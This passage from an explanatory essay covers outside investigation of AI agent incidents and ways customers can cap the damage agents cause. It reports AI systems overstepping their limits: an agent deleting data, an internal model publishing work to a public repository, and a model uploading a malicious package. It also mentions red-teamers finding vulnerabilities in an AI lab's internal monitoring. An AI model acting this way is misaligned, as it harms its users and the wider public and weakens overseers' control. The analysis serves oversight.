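Anthropic has shown that a company can make an unfavourable correction to its own account. In July 2026, it described its first three incidents as closer to operational failures, because the models' written reasoning suggested they believed they were in a simulation. In September, after replays and a closer analysis, it concluded that the models had reasoned in a biased way and acted recklessly. It said it should not have made such strong claims based on the written reasoning. An outside reviewer who had only the July account could not have found that error.

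METR has proposed that outside investigators ask whether a developer's planned countermeasures would reliably address the root cause. According to The Decoder, the investigators would need to run the models themselves, reproduce the behaviour, read complete transcripts and interview staff. In *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026), Apollo Research goes further and asks that evaluators get the same access as employees. Apollo has an interest in the proposal because it is trying to become such an evaluator, but it is right that tests of a finished model can't reveal failures from earlier in development.

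Existing reviews fall short of that. *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) relied only on Anthropic's internal report. Anthropic could have vetoed publication or removed any passage, but it removed nothing and the reviewers kept their conclusions. Anthropic has agreed to give METR much wider access to investigate the cybersecurity incidents, including access to staff and to transcripts from outside the incident period. As of late November, METR's *Updates* page listed no report from that investigation.

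Outside testing can find faults even when access is limited. The same page describes a three-week exercise, published in October, in which one employee each from METR and Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation, tested OpenAI's internal monitoring and found several new vulnerabilities. A customer deciding whether to trust a repair should give more weight to a result like this than to the vendor's statement that nothing serious has happened since the repair.

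### Capping the damage

A customer may not need to know whether a vendor's repair worked if the worst thing the agent can do is easy to undo, because the customer can then tolerate a wide range of failure rates.

The earlier customer, who gains $4 a run and loses $250,000 in a disaster, would need more than 15 years of clean runs to show that the agent was worth using. If backups that the agent can't reach cut the cost of a deletion to $500 of staff time, the customer breaks even at one deletion in 125 runs. About 375 clean runs, or 11 days of use, are then enough to rule out a higher rate, and it hardly matters whether the true rate is one in 10,000 or one in 100,000.

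This is the best answer to the difficulty of measuring rare disasters, and it is enough for many deletions. But the backup has to be kept until someone notices the loss. According to Replit's *Data recovery* page, customers on its Core plan get seven days of history for a live database. That would have saved Lemkin's data but not the invoices. Backups also copy errors, so if an agent slowly alters prices or customer records, every recent backup may contain the errors, and somebody has to work out which version to trust.

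Some harm cannot be undone, such as the weekend PocketOS's clients spent without their bookings. While OpenAI's long-running system was an internal model, it published some of its work in a public code repository. OpenAI quickly withdrew the contribution, but other people had already seen and used the method. In the Mythos 5 incident, the model uploaded a malicious package to a public software library. The library removed the package in less than an hour, but 15 systems installed it.

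Customers can still limit some of these losses in advance. A payment card with a $200 limit caps what an agent can spend on it, and a ten-minute delay on outgoing mail gives a person time to stop a message. Neither helps once private data has left the company. The customer can keep such data away from the agent or have a person approve every transfer. However, most testers in Anthropic's August study approved a clearly dangerous command. A clinic can't withhold test results from an agent it wants to send them to patients, so the clinic still needs to know how often the agent sends them to the wrong person.
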